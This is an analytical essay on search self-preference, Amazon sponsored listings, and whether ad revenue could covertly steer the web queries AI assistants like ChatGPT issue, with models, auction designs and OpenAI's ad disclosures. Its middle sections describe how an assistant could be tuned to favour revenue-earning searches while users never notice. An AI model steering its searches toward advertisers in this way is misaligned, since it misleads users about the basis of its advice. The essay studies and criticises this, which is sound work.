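A search company can also profit by sending people to its own products, a practice economists call self-preference. Larry Page told Playboy in 2004 that web portals had a conflict of interest when they showed their own content above better content elsewhere, and he compared this to taking money for search results. Google later began putting boxes for its own maps, flights and shopping services at the top of its results.

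Benjamin Edelman and Zhenyu Lai measured how one of these boxes, Google's Flight Search, affected people's clicks. Google had introduced the box for some searches but not for others that meant nearly the same thing. For example, "cheap flights from sfo to san" brought up the box, while "cheaper flights from sfo to san" did not. Edelman and Lai compared clicks on thousands of such searches before and after Google introduced the box. People who type "cheaper" may differ a little from people who type "cheap", but this would not distort the comparison if the difference stayed the same over time.

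*Google's Exclusive Flight Search OneBox*, Edelman and Lai's summary of the working paper, reports that the box reduced the click rate on unpaid results by 65% and raised the click rate on ads by 85%. The published version, *Design of Search Engine Services* (2016), reports a smaller effect on ads, with clicks on ads rising by more than half and clicks on unpaid results falling by about the same amount.

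The box for Google's own service helped other companies' ads, especially those of online travel agencies that people often visited after these searches. Some travelers may have already been looking for a particular agency and clicked its ad because the box had pushed its free link down the page. If so, the agency had to pay Google for a visitor it would previously have received for free, much as Brin and Page had suspected with the airline.

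Not all of Google's boxes have this effect. Chiou contrasts the flight findings with those for Zagat, a restaurant review service that Google owned. Google Flights shows prices and so competes directly with travel agencies, whereas a restaurant rating may encourage people to look at other review sites.

In a much broader audit, *How We Analyzed Google's Search Results* (2020), journalists at The Markup ran 15,269 searches on a simulated iPhone X and measured the area each kind of result took up. Google's own links and text filled 62.6% of the first screen, the part a user sees before scrolling. Outside websites had 19.2%, and most of the rest went to ads and to copies of publishers' pages that Google stored on its servers. In one search in five, the first screen had no ordinary link to an outside site.

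Google called the method "flawed and misleading", The Markup (2020) reported the next day. The searches came from Google's list of trending topics, which Google said were more likely than ordinary searches to bring up its information boxes. The Markup's count of Google content also included text that Google had copied from other sites to answer questions directly. Users may like these answers because they can learn a fact, such as an actor's age, without opening another page. But when the journalists tried other definitions of Google content, Google still took up more of the first screen than anyone else.

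Ads took up only 1% of the full results page in this audit, probably because few people buy anything when they look up a news story or a celebrity. The audit therefore shows how Google promoted its own services but tells us little about how advertisers influence searches for things to buy.

Regulators have disagreed about whether it is illegal for a search engine to favor its own services. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for abusing its dominance in search by favoring its own comparison shopping service, Google Shopping. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The FTC had closed a similar investigation in 2013, concluding that Google could plausibly justify favoring its own content as an improvement for users.

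### Sponsored products on Amazon

Amazon's search results are a more direct test of what happens when companies can pay to appear first, because the ads are for the same kinds of products as the organic results, and often for the very same products. In *Sponsored is the New Organic*, Dash, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) ran 4,800 searches on Amazon's American, Indian, German and French sites. They ran 1,000 queries once on each site in its ordinary search, and 50 queries four times on each site within a chosen product category, where Amazon lists more results. For each ad, they looked for the same product further down among the organic results to see where Amazon would have ranked it without payment.

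At least one ad appeared above the first organic result in 87% of the ordinary searches, and there were usually two or three. Dash and colleagues report that nearly 30% of all results were sponsored, but they seem to have divided the number of ads by the number of organic results instead of by the total. Their counts of 638,000 ads and 2.4 million organic results give a share of about 21%.

Many of the products in the top ads would have ranked far lower without payment. In the ordinary searches, between 38% (in India) and 54% (in Germany) of these products did not appear in the first three pages of organic results. Dash and colleagues also report average organic positions beyond 100 for most searches, but that figure is less reliable. They gave any product missing from the organic list the last position on it, and a few such products can greatly raise an average.

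The researchers then compared the average price of the top ads with that of the same number of top organic results. They write that the ads were at least 50% more expensive in more than half of cases, which appears to be an overstatement. For the United States, they report that the ads were more expensive in 71% of the category searches but at least 20% more expensive in 81%, which cannot both be shares of the same searches. The numbers fit if the 81% covers only the searches in which the ads were more expensive, and the table below corrects for this.

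| Site (category searches) | Ad above the first organic result | Top ads more expensive on average | Top ads at least 50% more expensive | Top ads had lower average ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 77% | 71% | 45% | 44% |
| India | 84% | 77% | 42% | 47% |
| Germany | 89% | 81% | 57% | 57% |
| France | 89% | 74% | 36% | 60% |

The last three columns cover only searches with an ad above the first organic result. The difference in price is large even after the correction. Customer ratings differed much less, so the higher-priced products were not reliably the ones customers liked better.

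The comparison does not prove that the ads were worse value. Dash and colleagues compared prices per listing, so a large pack of baby wipes would look expensive next to a small one. Amazon's organic ranking also uses past clicks and purchases, and cheap products may rank well partly because more people buy them. A shopper who wanted something more durable might do better with the advertised product.

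Amazon says ads help new sellers who would otherwise struggle to be seen on its site. Some ads probably do, but nearly half of the top ads in ordinary American searches were for products with at least 1,000 ratings. The median product the researchers saw on the American site had 57 ratings.

Paid placement may also affect the organic results over time. According to the FTC, which sued Amazon in 2023, Amazon found in its own experiments that advertised products were 46 times more likely to get a click. Clicks help determine the organic ranking, so a seller who pays for an ad today might rank higher later without one. Dash and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it. If this happens, removing every result marked "Sponsored" would not remove all the influence of advertising.

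The FTC also alleges that Amazon knew its ads made search results worse and kept adding them because the ad revenue exceeded the sales it lost. Brin and Page had worried about the same trade-off, because a search engine that finds the right product immediately gives sellers less reason to buy ads.

### How far the comparison with assistants goes

The studies of Google and Amazon are good evidence that search companies put what earns them money where people look first, and the flight study shows that placement affects what people click. Google also runs an assistant, and the same commercial pressures probably reach it. But there is no comparable evidence that a search engine secretly rewrote organic queries for money. Because parts of the Google trial were kept secret, this could have happened without the public learning of it. The secrecy is a reason to keep looking, but it isn't evidence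 that the rewriting happened.

Query rewriting would be easier to hide in an assistant than in a search engine. A parent who searched for "children's clothing" and got a page full of one brand would probably notice, which is one reason some readers doubted Gray's story from the start. Someone who asks an assistant the same question usually sees only the answer. Assistants also already add brand names to queries, apparently without anyone paying for them, so a paid name could look exactly like an unpaid one.

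Google controls both its search index and its assistant, so it could favor a company in the ranking without changing the query. An assistant company that buys its search results from someone else has little say over the ranking but full control over the query. Changing the query would be one of the few ways it could favor its advertisers before the assistant reads the results.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Much of the harm in the Google and Amazon studies comes from screen layout, because people see the ads first and may not scroll past them. A program can read the whole page and discard the results marked as ads, although the order of results can still sway it, as Xiao and Yu found. An assistant funded only by subscriptions also has no advertisers to please.

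Some assistants reveal their queries, which also makes their searches easier to check than a search engine's interpretation of a query. Gray had to rely on a slide that she saw for a few seconds. If someone suspected one of these assistants of adding a clothing brand for money, they could ask it about children's clothes a thousand times and count how often the brand appeared in its queries, though the count alone would not show whether anyone had paid.

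## How could ad revenue change the query an assistant writes?

A service that sells ads earns money when someone sees or clicks one, so the wording of an assistant's query affects revenue only if it leads to better-paying ads or more clicks. There is no public evidence that any company trades answer quality for ad revenue when its assistant writes queries. But the gain from doing so is easy to estimate, and a company could end up making the trade without anyone deciding to.

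### What a click is worth

According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, ChatGPT selects ads through a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In the textbook version of this auction, the company multiplies each bid by a score for how well the ad fits the conversation. The ad with the highest result wins, and its advertiser pays the lowest price per click that would still have won. OpenAI recommends that advertisers who pay per click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5.

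Suppose an appliance shop bids $4 and its ad has a relevance of 0.5, while a department store bids $5 with a relevance of 0.3. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Multiplying bid by relevance gives scores of 2.0 and 1.5, so the shop wins despite its lower bid. It needed a score of only 1.5 to win, so it pays 1.5 ÷ 0.5 = $3 per click. If 1% of the people who see the ad click it, the company expects to earn 3 cents each time it shows the ad.

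As in the earlier example of Google's keyword matching, stronger competition raises the price even if the same ad wins. If the conversation turned further towards buying and the department store's relevance rose to 0.36, the shop would pay $3.60.

A conversation about repairs would probably earn the company much less. If the only suitable ad is for door seals, the advertiser pays 40 cents per click, and 0.5% of users click on it, the company can expect to earn a fifth of a cent per conversation.

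### Trading answer quality for revenue

A simple model describes the choice between two queries. Suppose the assistant issues whichever query has the highest value of

u + λr

Here u is the quality of the resulting answer on a scale from 0 to 1, r is the expected ad revenue in dollars, and λ (lambda) is the weight on revenue. For the user with the leaking washing machine, the assistant could search for repair advice or for "best washing machines 2026".

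| Query | u | r | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 2 | Total at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.80 | $0.002 | 0.800 | 0.804 | 0.806 |
| Buying | 0.74 | $0.03 | 0.740 | 0.800 | 0.830 |

The buying query lowers quality by 0.06 and adds $0.028 in revenue, so it scores higher once λ exceeds 0.06 ÷ 0.028, or about 2.1 quality units per dollar. At that value of λ, the company would give up a hundredth of the quality scale for about half a cent. Over a million such requests, the buying query would bring in an extra $28,000.

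If the two queries differed in quality by only 0.005, a λ of about 0.18 would be enough. Revenue would therefore change the choice in close cases first, where users and testers are least likely to notice a worse answer.

When λ is zero, the assistant chooses the repair query. If a higher λ regularly makes it choose the buying query instead, that is query steering. If the buying query led to the better answer, the assistant would choose it even at λ = 0, and ad revenue would not be the reason for the choice.

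The model leaves out the fact that assistants often issue several queries. A company could keep the repair query and add the buying one, which would probably harm the answer less than replacing it. But at the $14 per 1,000 queries that Google charges developers, the extra search would use up half of the added revenue. The model also assumes that the company knows u and r before it searches. In practice the company has to estimate both, and revenue is much easier to measure, because the company can count clicks but rarely finds out whether its advice fixed the machine. The model also leaves out the cost of users who leave because of bad advice.

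This formula can describe a company's behavior even if nobody there has written it down. If the company's decisions consistently favor queries that earn more over queries of higher quality, λ is above zero, whatever anyone intended.

### How revenue could gain a weight

The most direct way would be an instruction in the system prompt. A company could tell its assistant to search for current models whenever a user mentions an appliance, without mentioning ads in the instruction. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) includes system prompts and stored memory among the places where commercial interests could enter an assistant without users seeing them. A company could prevent this by keeping its advertising staff away from the system prompt, and it could publish the prompt so that outsiders can check.

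Revenue could also enter through training. Developers usually reward a search model for correct answers, but they could add expected ad income to the reward. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, work out what a similar objective does to an assistant's replies. Their system tries to please advertisers while staying close to an ordinary model that serves the user. In the ideal solution, the probability of each reply is proportional to

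(its probability under the ordinary model) × e^(advertisers' reward ÷ τ)

The number τ (tau) sets how closely the system follows the ordinary model, so a low τ has much the same effect as a high λ.

The same formula applies to queries. Suppose the ordinary model would issue the buying query 10% of the time and the repair query 90%, and that advertisers' reward is 1 for the buying query and 0 for the repair query. The share of buying queries rises to 23% with τ = 1, 45% with τ = 0.5, and 86% with τ = 0.25. No single query would look suspicious, because the ordinary model sometimes issued the buying query too.

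Soumalias and colleagues get this effect without retraining, by generating several replies and choosing among them. *LLM-Auction* (2025) instead trains the model for the auction, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. Both papers deal with replies, and neither tests search queries.

Leaving ad revenue out of the reward would remove the most obvious way for it to influence the model, but advertising could still get into the training data. Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, warn that a model trained on users' reactions to answers containing sponsored material may learn to favor the sponsored products, with no record that the promotion was paid for. Deleting only the ads could teach the model to make things up, because users' replies may then refer to products that no longer appear in the conversation. A company could avoid both problems by leaving those conversations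 out of the training data, though it would lose some useful feedback.

Steering could also result from ordinary product testing. Companies often give two versions of a product to random groups of users and keep the one that does better. Suppose version A issues the buying query for 10% of requests like the one about the leak, and version B does so for 15%. With the numbers above, revenue per 1,000 requests is 29% higher with B ($6.20 instead of $4.80), while average quality is only slightly lower (0.791 instead of 0.794). A manager would see a large gain in revenue and no obvious loss. If the company chose B, it would be selecting for steering, even though no one had looked at a query.

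Something close to this happened at Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, report that a bug in one test gave users very poor search results. Yet two of Bing's main measures of success rose sharply, queries per user by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked more ads because the ads were more relevant by comparison.

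In that case, the results were bad enough for Microsoft to recognize the problem. A slight shift in an assistant's queries would be much harder to spot. Kohavi and colleagues recommend judging tests mainly by sessions per user, which measures how often people come back, and pursuing revenue only when that measure does not fall. This would help, but a 0.003 drop in quality might affect return visits too little for a test to detect. Comparing the two versions' queries would be a more direct safeguard, and the company already has the records it needs.

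A search-index supplier that also sells ads has its own reasons to want commercial queries. It could offer the assistant company a share of the ad revenue from each search, which would give that company a reason to issue queries that attract ads. The supplier could also change the results instead of the query. In one design that Qiu and Mei describe, an advertiser's payment raises a page's retrieval score, so the assistant reads different pages and the user never finds out. Product names on those pages could then appear in the assistant's next queries.

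A contract with a flat fee per search and no paid results would remove the first incentive. The assistant company could also send a sample of its queries to a second index and look for products that only the original index favors. Qiu and Mei note that outsiders usually can't see the ranking scores, which would make this check difficult for them.

A query can affect ad revenue even if the part of the assistant that writes it has no access to advertising data. A search for "best washing machines 2026" will probably lead to an answer that names new machines, which gives an ad system that reads the conversation more sellers to match. OpenAI tells advertisers that its system considers the context and intent of the current conversation, and *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes that Google uses the text of its AI-generated search summaries when it selects ads for them.

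This indirect effect makes some queries more profitable than others without itself giving revenue any weight in the choice of query. A test or training reward based on revenue can then favor the more profitable queries. A company could prevent this by choosing the ad from the user's own words before the assistant searches. Both queries would then earn the same amount from that request, so no value of λ would favor either one. This protection would weaken in a long conversation, because each answer influences what the user types next.

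### Auctions for the answer itself

Most research on advertising in assistants is about selling influence over the answer, which comes after the query. *Sponsored Question Answering* (Mordo, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2024) proposes an auction similar to the u + λr model. The assistant writes an organic answer, then creates a sponsored version for each advertiser by blending in its ad. It shows the version with the highest sum of usefulness to the user and the advertiser's bid.

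Suppose answer A is worth $5 to the user and its advertiser bids $2, while answer B is worth $3 to the user and its advertiser bids $5. B wins because its value and bid add up to $8, against $7 for A. B's advertiser pays the lowest bid that would still have won, which is $7 − $3 = $4. That covers A's $2 bid plus the $2 of value the user loses by getting B instead of A. The advertiser therefore pays for the user's loss, but the money goes to the company instead of the user.

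Because the winner's payment doesn't depend on its own bid, advertisers do best by bidding what the placement is worth to them. But Mordo and colleagues prove that the winning answer need not be the most useful one. Their auction also requires the company to choose one of the sponsored answers, so the organic answer can't win on its own. They argue that companies should label sponsored answers and let users choose to see only organic ones.

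Later designs try to limit the damage. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) sets a minimum price that admits an ad only if it increases total welfare, which includes the value of the ordinary content. Wu and Bao suggest requiring an answer with ads to be at least a fraction α as useful as the answer without them. The same rule could apply to queries. In the washing machine example, the buying query provides 0.74 ÷ 0.80, or 92.5%, of the repair query's quality. It would fail if α were 0.95 and pass if α were 0.9, so the result depends on who sets α and who measures quality.

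*LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) treats some of a model's neurons, the small computing units inside it, as goods for sale. Advertisers pay to strengthen the model's tendency to recommend their brands, and the system charges them more when this makes the answer worse. If the altered model also wrote the search queries, the change might affect those too.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that finishes its answer first, then inserts prewritten, labeled ads between passages without changing a word of the answer. Advertisers bid on broad categories such as hotels or airlines and never see the user's request. The model would not see the bids when it writes search queries. But the system still matches ads to the answer's text, so an answer about new washing machines would offer better places for washing machine ads.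 A company that used revenue to choose between model versions could therefore still end up with one whose queries are steered toward such answers.

### Sponsored follow-up questions

An advertiser could also pay openly to influence what the user asks next. Many assistants suggest follow-up questions below an answer, and the assistant's provider could sell one of these slots. Perplexity began experimenting with sponsored follow-up questions in 2024 and has reportedly since phased them out, according to Qiu and Mei.

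Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang (2025), in *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them*, describe how such a market could work. In their example, a user asks about running shoes. The user may run on trails or roads and may be experienced or a beginner, with all four combinations equally likely. One advertiser sells professional trail shoes and makes $50 per sale, and the other sells beginner road shoes and makes $30. The assistant has room for one ad and can first suggest one of two follow-ups. Whether the user clicks the suggestion shows which ad is more likely to lead to a sale.

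| Suggested follow-up | User's response | Probability | Ad's value to trail shoe seller | Ad's value to road shoe seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am looking for trail running shoes" | Clicks | 1/2 | $30 | $0 |
| "I am looking for trail running shoes" | Ignores it | 1/2 | $0 | $18 |
| "I am an experienced trail runner" | Clicks | 1/4 | $45 | $0 |
| "I am an experienced trail runner" | Ignores it | 3/4 | $5 | $12 |

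After each response, the assistant shows whichever ad is worth more. With the suggestion about trail shoes, the average value is half of $30 plus half of $18, or $24. With the other suggestion, the average is a quarter of $45 plus three quarters of $12, or $20.25. Without a suggestion, the assistant could do no better than showing everyone the trail shoe ad, for an average of $15. It therefore chooses the suggestion about trail shoes.

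Bhawalkar and colleagues recommend choosing the suggestion and the ad in a single auction. Each advertiser says what a sale is worth to it, and the system picks the suggestion with the highest average value. The winner of the ad slot pays the value of the next-best ad, as in an ordinary second-price auction. An advertiser also pays if its bid changed the suggestion in a way that cost the other advertisers money.

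Two separate auctions would be simpler to build but could work much worse. In the first auction, advertisers would bid on a suggestion according to the profit they expected from it, not the full value of the sale. A suggestion that reveals exactly what the user wants may attract two closely matched sellers, whose competition leaves neither with much profit and so little reason to pay for the suggestion. A seller that benefits from keeping the user's needs vague may outbid them both. Bhawalkar and colleagues construct an example in which, with 100 user types, separate auctions would choose a useless question and produce only about 3% of the possible value. The loss grows with the number of types.

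In this model, "value" means value to advertisers. Users benefit only to the extent that they buy things they want. For the leaking washing machine, "Show me new washing machines" could attract high bids, while "How do I check the hose?" might attract none, even though checking the hose could save the user hundreds of dollars. Bhawalkar and two colleagues all work at Google, and one of the colleagues also works at Purdue University. They warn that companies should take the "utmost care" when letting advertisers steer conversations, and add that they are not describing their employers' plans.

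They also note that the most popular search engines have policies against using ad revenue to choose suggested searches. Google makes an exception for a product that puts suggested searches on other publishers' websites. Those publishers can use revenue figures to help choose the suggestions, but Google still requires them to put users first. So revenue already has some influence on which searches are suggested there, but people can see the suggestions and decide whether to click.

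The main difference between a sponsored question and a steered query is that the user can see the sponsored question. If a user clicks a labeled suggestion about new washing machines and the assistant searches for them, it is faithfully following the user's request. The advertiser influenced that request, but the user could have ignored the suggestion.

### Would lost trust stop it?

A company might avoid steering because it could lose more than it gained. Kohavi and colleagues compare Bing's accidental revenue increase to a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money at first but eventually drives customers to competitors. In the washing machine example, steering earns an extra 2.8 cents. If a regular user is worth $20 in future profit, steering loses money when it raises the chance that the user leaves by more than 0.14 percentage points, or about 1 in 700.

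In Xu and colleagues' survey of 48 people in April 2025, 64.6% rated ads in assistants' responses as unacceptable and 4.2% as acceptable. Many worried that hidden ads would influence them. In an experiment by Qin and colleagues, cited in *Monetizing Intelligence*, labeling a product as an ad reduced trust in the assistant, even when users were looking for that kind of product. OpenAI, however, reported in March 2026 that its test of ads in ChatGPT had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". Those ads were labeled and appeared below the answer, so the result is weak evidence about how users would react if they discovered that queries were being steered.

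The bigger problem is that most users would never discover the steering. Someone whose washing machine leaks sees a sensible list of new models, buys one and is happy with it, without learning that a different search would have led to a cheap door seal. That person may be hardly more likely to stop using the assistant, and the company keeps the extra revenue. A company that worries only about its reputation may even prefer hidden steering to labeled ads if only the ads reduce trust.

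Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr (2026), in *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation*, reach a similar conclusion with a formal model. A platform sells two products, earns more from one of them and decides which one each customer sees first. When customers can't see how the platform decides, they can't react to a change in its method. In the platform's most profitable outcome, it always shows the higher-earning product first. In some other outcomes, however, customers distrust whatever comes first, so the platform earns less.

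In this model, making the method visible helps customers when they already think the more profitable product might suit them. But when they doubt it, the platform may show some of them the less suitable product first, to persuade them to look at the other one. Customers who have no time to look further then buy the less suitable product.

Competition has limits for similar reasons. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models a personal assistant that compares recommendations from rival platforms, each of which can exaggerate how good its product is. If the assistant keeps no record of past exaggeration, every platform can end up making the highest possible claim, leaving the assistant to choose at random. With a record, the assistant can discount claims from platforms that misled it before, but it needs time to learn. In one example, a user could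 stay with a platform whose products are worth 0.5 or choose among 20 platforms, one of which offers products worth 1 and 18 of which offer nothing useful. After ten choices, the average value from comparing all 20 is at most 0.15.

Even this model is optimistic for users, because in it the assistant learns exactly how good each chosen product was. People who choose between assistants rarely get such clear feedback on a search. If they ask two assistants about the leak and both recommend new machines, they may reasonably conclude that the old one isn't worth fixing.

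Removing ads completely would also have a downside. *Monetizing Intelligence* points out that limits on advertising reduce commercial interference but also the income that can make a good free service worth providing. An assistant with no ad revenue might search less often for people who don't pay. In the u + λr model, a company could use ad income to raise u for everyone while keeping λ at zero, but users who can't see the queries have little way of knowing whether it does.

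## Do today's assistants keep advertising apart from their searches?

ChatGPT carries ads, and OpenAI promises that they do not influence its answers, a policy it calls "answer independence". OpenAI's disclosures about its ad system make this promise plausible for the text of an answer, but the company has said much less about the web searches ChatGPT runs before answering. Other companies' policies range from Google's, which allows sponsored listings inside AI-written responses, to Anthropic's, which rules out ads.

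### ChatGPT's ads

OpenAI announced its plan for ads in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026 and began testing them in the United States on 9 February. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the ads go to logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month according to Fortune (2026). People on the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans see none. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages. OpenAI mentions no such option for Go subscribers, who would have to move to a more expensive plan to avoid ads. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that the company has said it will always offer a plan without ads, but left open the possibility of extending them to other paid plans.

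The ads then spread quickly. The dates below come from OpenAI's announcements, except the last, which comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 February | The test begins in the United States |
| 26 March | OpenAI says that pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand will start within weeks |
| 11 August | OpenAI announces the launch in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea |
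| 31 August | OpenAI opens self-service buying across India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, and puts the total at over 40 countries |
| 22 October | EconoTimes reports that the ads reach 89 countries |

ChatGPT shows ads below its responses and labels them as sponsored. OpenAI says it doesn't show ads to people it knows or predicts to be under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health and politics. A question about chest pain should therefore earn OpenAI nothing from ads, which removes the most obvious commercial reason to slant the searches ChatGPT runs to answer it, but that reason remains for a question about a washing machine.

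Advertisers can give OpenAI "context hints", which describe the conversations, topics or keywords that suit their products, but they cannot buy a place beside a particular question. An appliance shop might write "leaking washing machines" or "whether to repair or replace an appliance". OpenAI's system weighs these hints along with the conversation, the wording of the ad and the page it links to, so a hint does not guarantee that the ad will appear. OpenAI then chooses the ad through the relevance-weighted, second-price auction described earlier. In February, OpenAI said that if several advertisers suited a chat, it would show the most relevant one first, but the auction also takes their bids into account.

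Context hints may reduce the incentive for the company that runs an assistant to steer its queries. In the earlier washing machine example, the company earned more by searching for new machines because the repair conversation attracted only an ad for door seals. If a shop that sells new machines can ask to reach people with leaks, its ad can compete for the space below an honest answer about repairs, and the company gains less by changing the search.

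In the American test, OpenAI matched ads to users' past chats and earlier reactions to ads, as well as to the topic of the current conversation. OpenAI now says that its use of this additional information depends on the user's country and settings. This may be why *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes ads chosen from the current topic alone, without past chats or memories.

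### Two sets of queries from one conversation

When a free user asks ChatGPT about a leaking washing machine, OpenAI's software may write two sets of queries. It sends one set to a web index to find pages for the answer, and the other to a store of ads to find candidates for the space below the answer.

OpenAI described the second process in the post *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*, dated 21 October 2026 on its *Engineering* page. EconoTimes explained the main steps the next day. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers like those Google's RankEmbed uses. It compares these with the ads using an index that finds close matches quickly but occasionally misses one. A language model that OpenAI has trained further for this task then interprets the chat and selects candidate ads.

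The system then checks whether each nominated ad is eligible, relevant and likely to engage the user, applies the advertiser's targeting and budget, and removes duplicates. The auction, not the language model, sets the placement and the price. The system can still drop an ad at the end if it seems inappropriate or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction for the ad that appears.

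OpenAI tells advertisers in *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* that ChatGPT considers what people intend "instead of matching ads to simple search queries". This is compatible with using ad queries, because OpenAI writes them and advertisers do not choose or bid on them. OpenAI's ad system also makes the delivery decisions, even when a business buys through an outside firm. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* describes one such arrangement, in which the outside firms' software handles budgets and bids.

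EconoTimes reports that ChatGPT's ad system uses services, models and code separate from those that generate the response, and that a delay or failure in the ad system does not hold up the answer. This is good evidence against the crudest kind of steering, in which the assistant checks the highest bid before deciding what to search for. It is not conclusive, because a program can use information when it is available and carry on without it when it isn't.

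Keeping the code separate also doesn't block the slower routes described earlier, such as choosing between versions of ChatGPT by how much revenue they bring in. The ad system still receives information from the conversation. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that the ad model interprets intent over several turns. Those turns include ChatGPT's answers, which can draw on its searches, so the searches can affect which ads fit.

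Some newer ads appear before ChatGPT finishes its response. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports a test of ads that fill the processing time between prompts, and OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduces picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. OpenAI has to pick these ads before the response is finished, so the finished text cannot affect the choice. This reduces the incentive to steer that response, although earlier answers in the same conversation could still affect which ad is chosen.

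Advertisers cannot see the ad queries. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, reports that OpenAI does not plan to show them results for individual prompts either. They get only totals, such as views, clicks and spending. Some of this secrecy protects users, because a query written from a private conversation might mention a divorce or a street name. But OpenAI could publish only those ad queries that had each come from thousands of conversations. That would reveal little about any one person and would show how the system turns users' requests into opportunities for advertising.

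An ad query selects ads and doesn't change the pages ChatGPT reads, so by itself it isn't query steering. If the ad system searches for "new front load washers" after someone mentions a leak, the worst direct result is an unhelpful ad. The ad query's wording would matter more if OpenAI used it, or the clicks that followed, to train the model that writes the issued queries. Advertisers might want to see the ad queries to learn what they are paying for, but anyone checking ChatGPT's advice needs the issued queries more.

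### What the promise covers

OpenAI promises, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It says in the next sentence that it optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user, but it does not mention searches in either sentence.

Read narrowly, OpenAI's promise covers only how ChatGPT writes the answer. ChatGPT could search for new washing machines because that attracts better-paying ads, then summarize the results fairly, without breaking the promise. Under a broader reading, this would break it, because the search determined what the answer could contain. Most users would probably read the promise broadly, and OpenAI would have a hard time defending the narrow reading in public.

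Even the broader reading covers only ads, not the income from them. If OpenAI kept a version of ChatGPT because it earned more from ads, no particular ad would have influenced any answer, but the pursuit of ad revenue would have. The sentence about helpfulness comes closer to ruling this out, although it does not say that OpenAI considers only helpfulness. When OpenAI announced its plan in January, it also said that it put user trust and experience ahead of revenue. Taken strictly, that would let revenue decide only between queries that serve the user equally well, but in practice a slightly worse query can easily seem just as good.

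Asad Awan, OpenAI's head of monetization, used different wording in May when he told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). This would also cover ChatGPT's queries if the model that writes them is the one Awan meant. OpenAI could remove the doubt by promising that neither ads nor ad revenue affect whether ChatGPT searches, what it searches for or which results it reads.

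OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT's answers also depends on what counts as an answer. The introduction that a model writes for each ad appears in the same conversation but is presumably part of the ad. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September, describes a test of Sponsored Agents, in which a user who clicks an ad can chat with an agent sponsored by a business. This is more open than a steered query, because the user has chosen to talk to a seller. But people may not realize that the agent could have different priorities from the assistant they were just using. If the agent searches the web, its queries may reasonably serve the sponsor, and OpenAI's promise may not cover them.

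Ads may become harder to tell apart from an assistant's advice if they fit naturally into the conversation, though they may also be less annoying. OpenAI wrote in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (August 2026) that it would look for ways for businesses to interact with people in "more native ways". A member of its ads staff, interviewed in aiadeconomy's *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, wanted ads to be "very native" in how they look and how the system ranks them.

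Outsiders can check some of this. Anyone on the Free plan can see whether the ads are labeled and stay below the answer, and OpenAI lets users find out why they saw a particular ad. Researchers can read many of ChatGPT's issued queries with browser tools. They cannot see the rewards OpenAI uses in training or the measures it uses to choose between versions of ChatGPT, which is where ad revenue would most likely have some influence. They also cannot compare the issued queries with the ad queries from the same conversation. That comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because two sets of queries about the same leaking machine will resemble each other whether or not one influenced the other.

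### Why critics doubt the promise will last

Zoë Hitzig, an economist at OpenAI, resigned as the American test began and gave her reasons in a New York Times essay that February. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried about later ones, because she thought a growing advertising business would give the company strong incentives to override its own rules.

OpenAI has already reversed its position on ads once. In 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the reversal followed internal documents projecting a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. Andrew Frank, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told the trade publication Digiday that ads in a system that gives advice create a "dual-alignment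 problem", because the company has to choose between users' trust and its advertising aims.

OpenAI's financial targets are one reason to take these worries seriously. Axios reported in May that the company aimed for $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. By 31 August, ads were earning $1 billion a year, or less than a dollar for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users. At that rate, they would bring in only about $330 million in the last four months of 2026, so ad revenue would have to grow much faster to reach even the 2026 target.

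OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in October. To earn $100 billion a year from them, it would need about $83 from each, including those whose plans have no ads. More users would lower that figure, but a hundredfold increase would exceed the world's population. OpenAI would have to show more ads, get more clicks or charge advertisers more. Conversations about shopping would help with all three, so an assistant that turned more of its conversations towards shopping would be worth a lot more.

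OpenAI replies that ads help pay for a free service that more than a billion people use, and that protecting their trust is its "North Star". In August it said its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience remained strong. Those measures, like the trust figures it reported in March, are weak evidence of how users would react to hidden steering.

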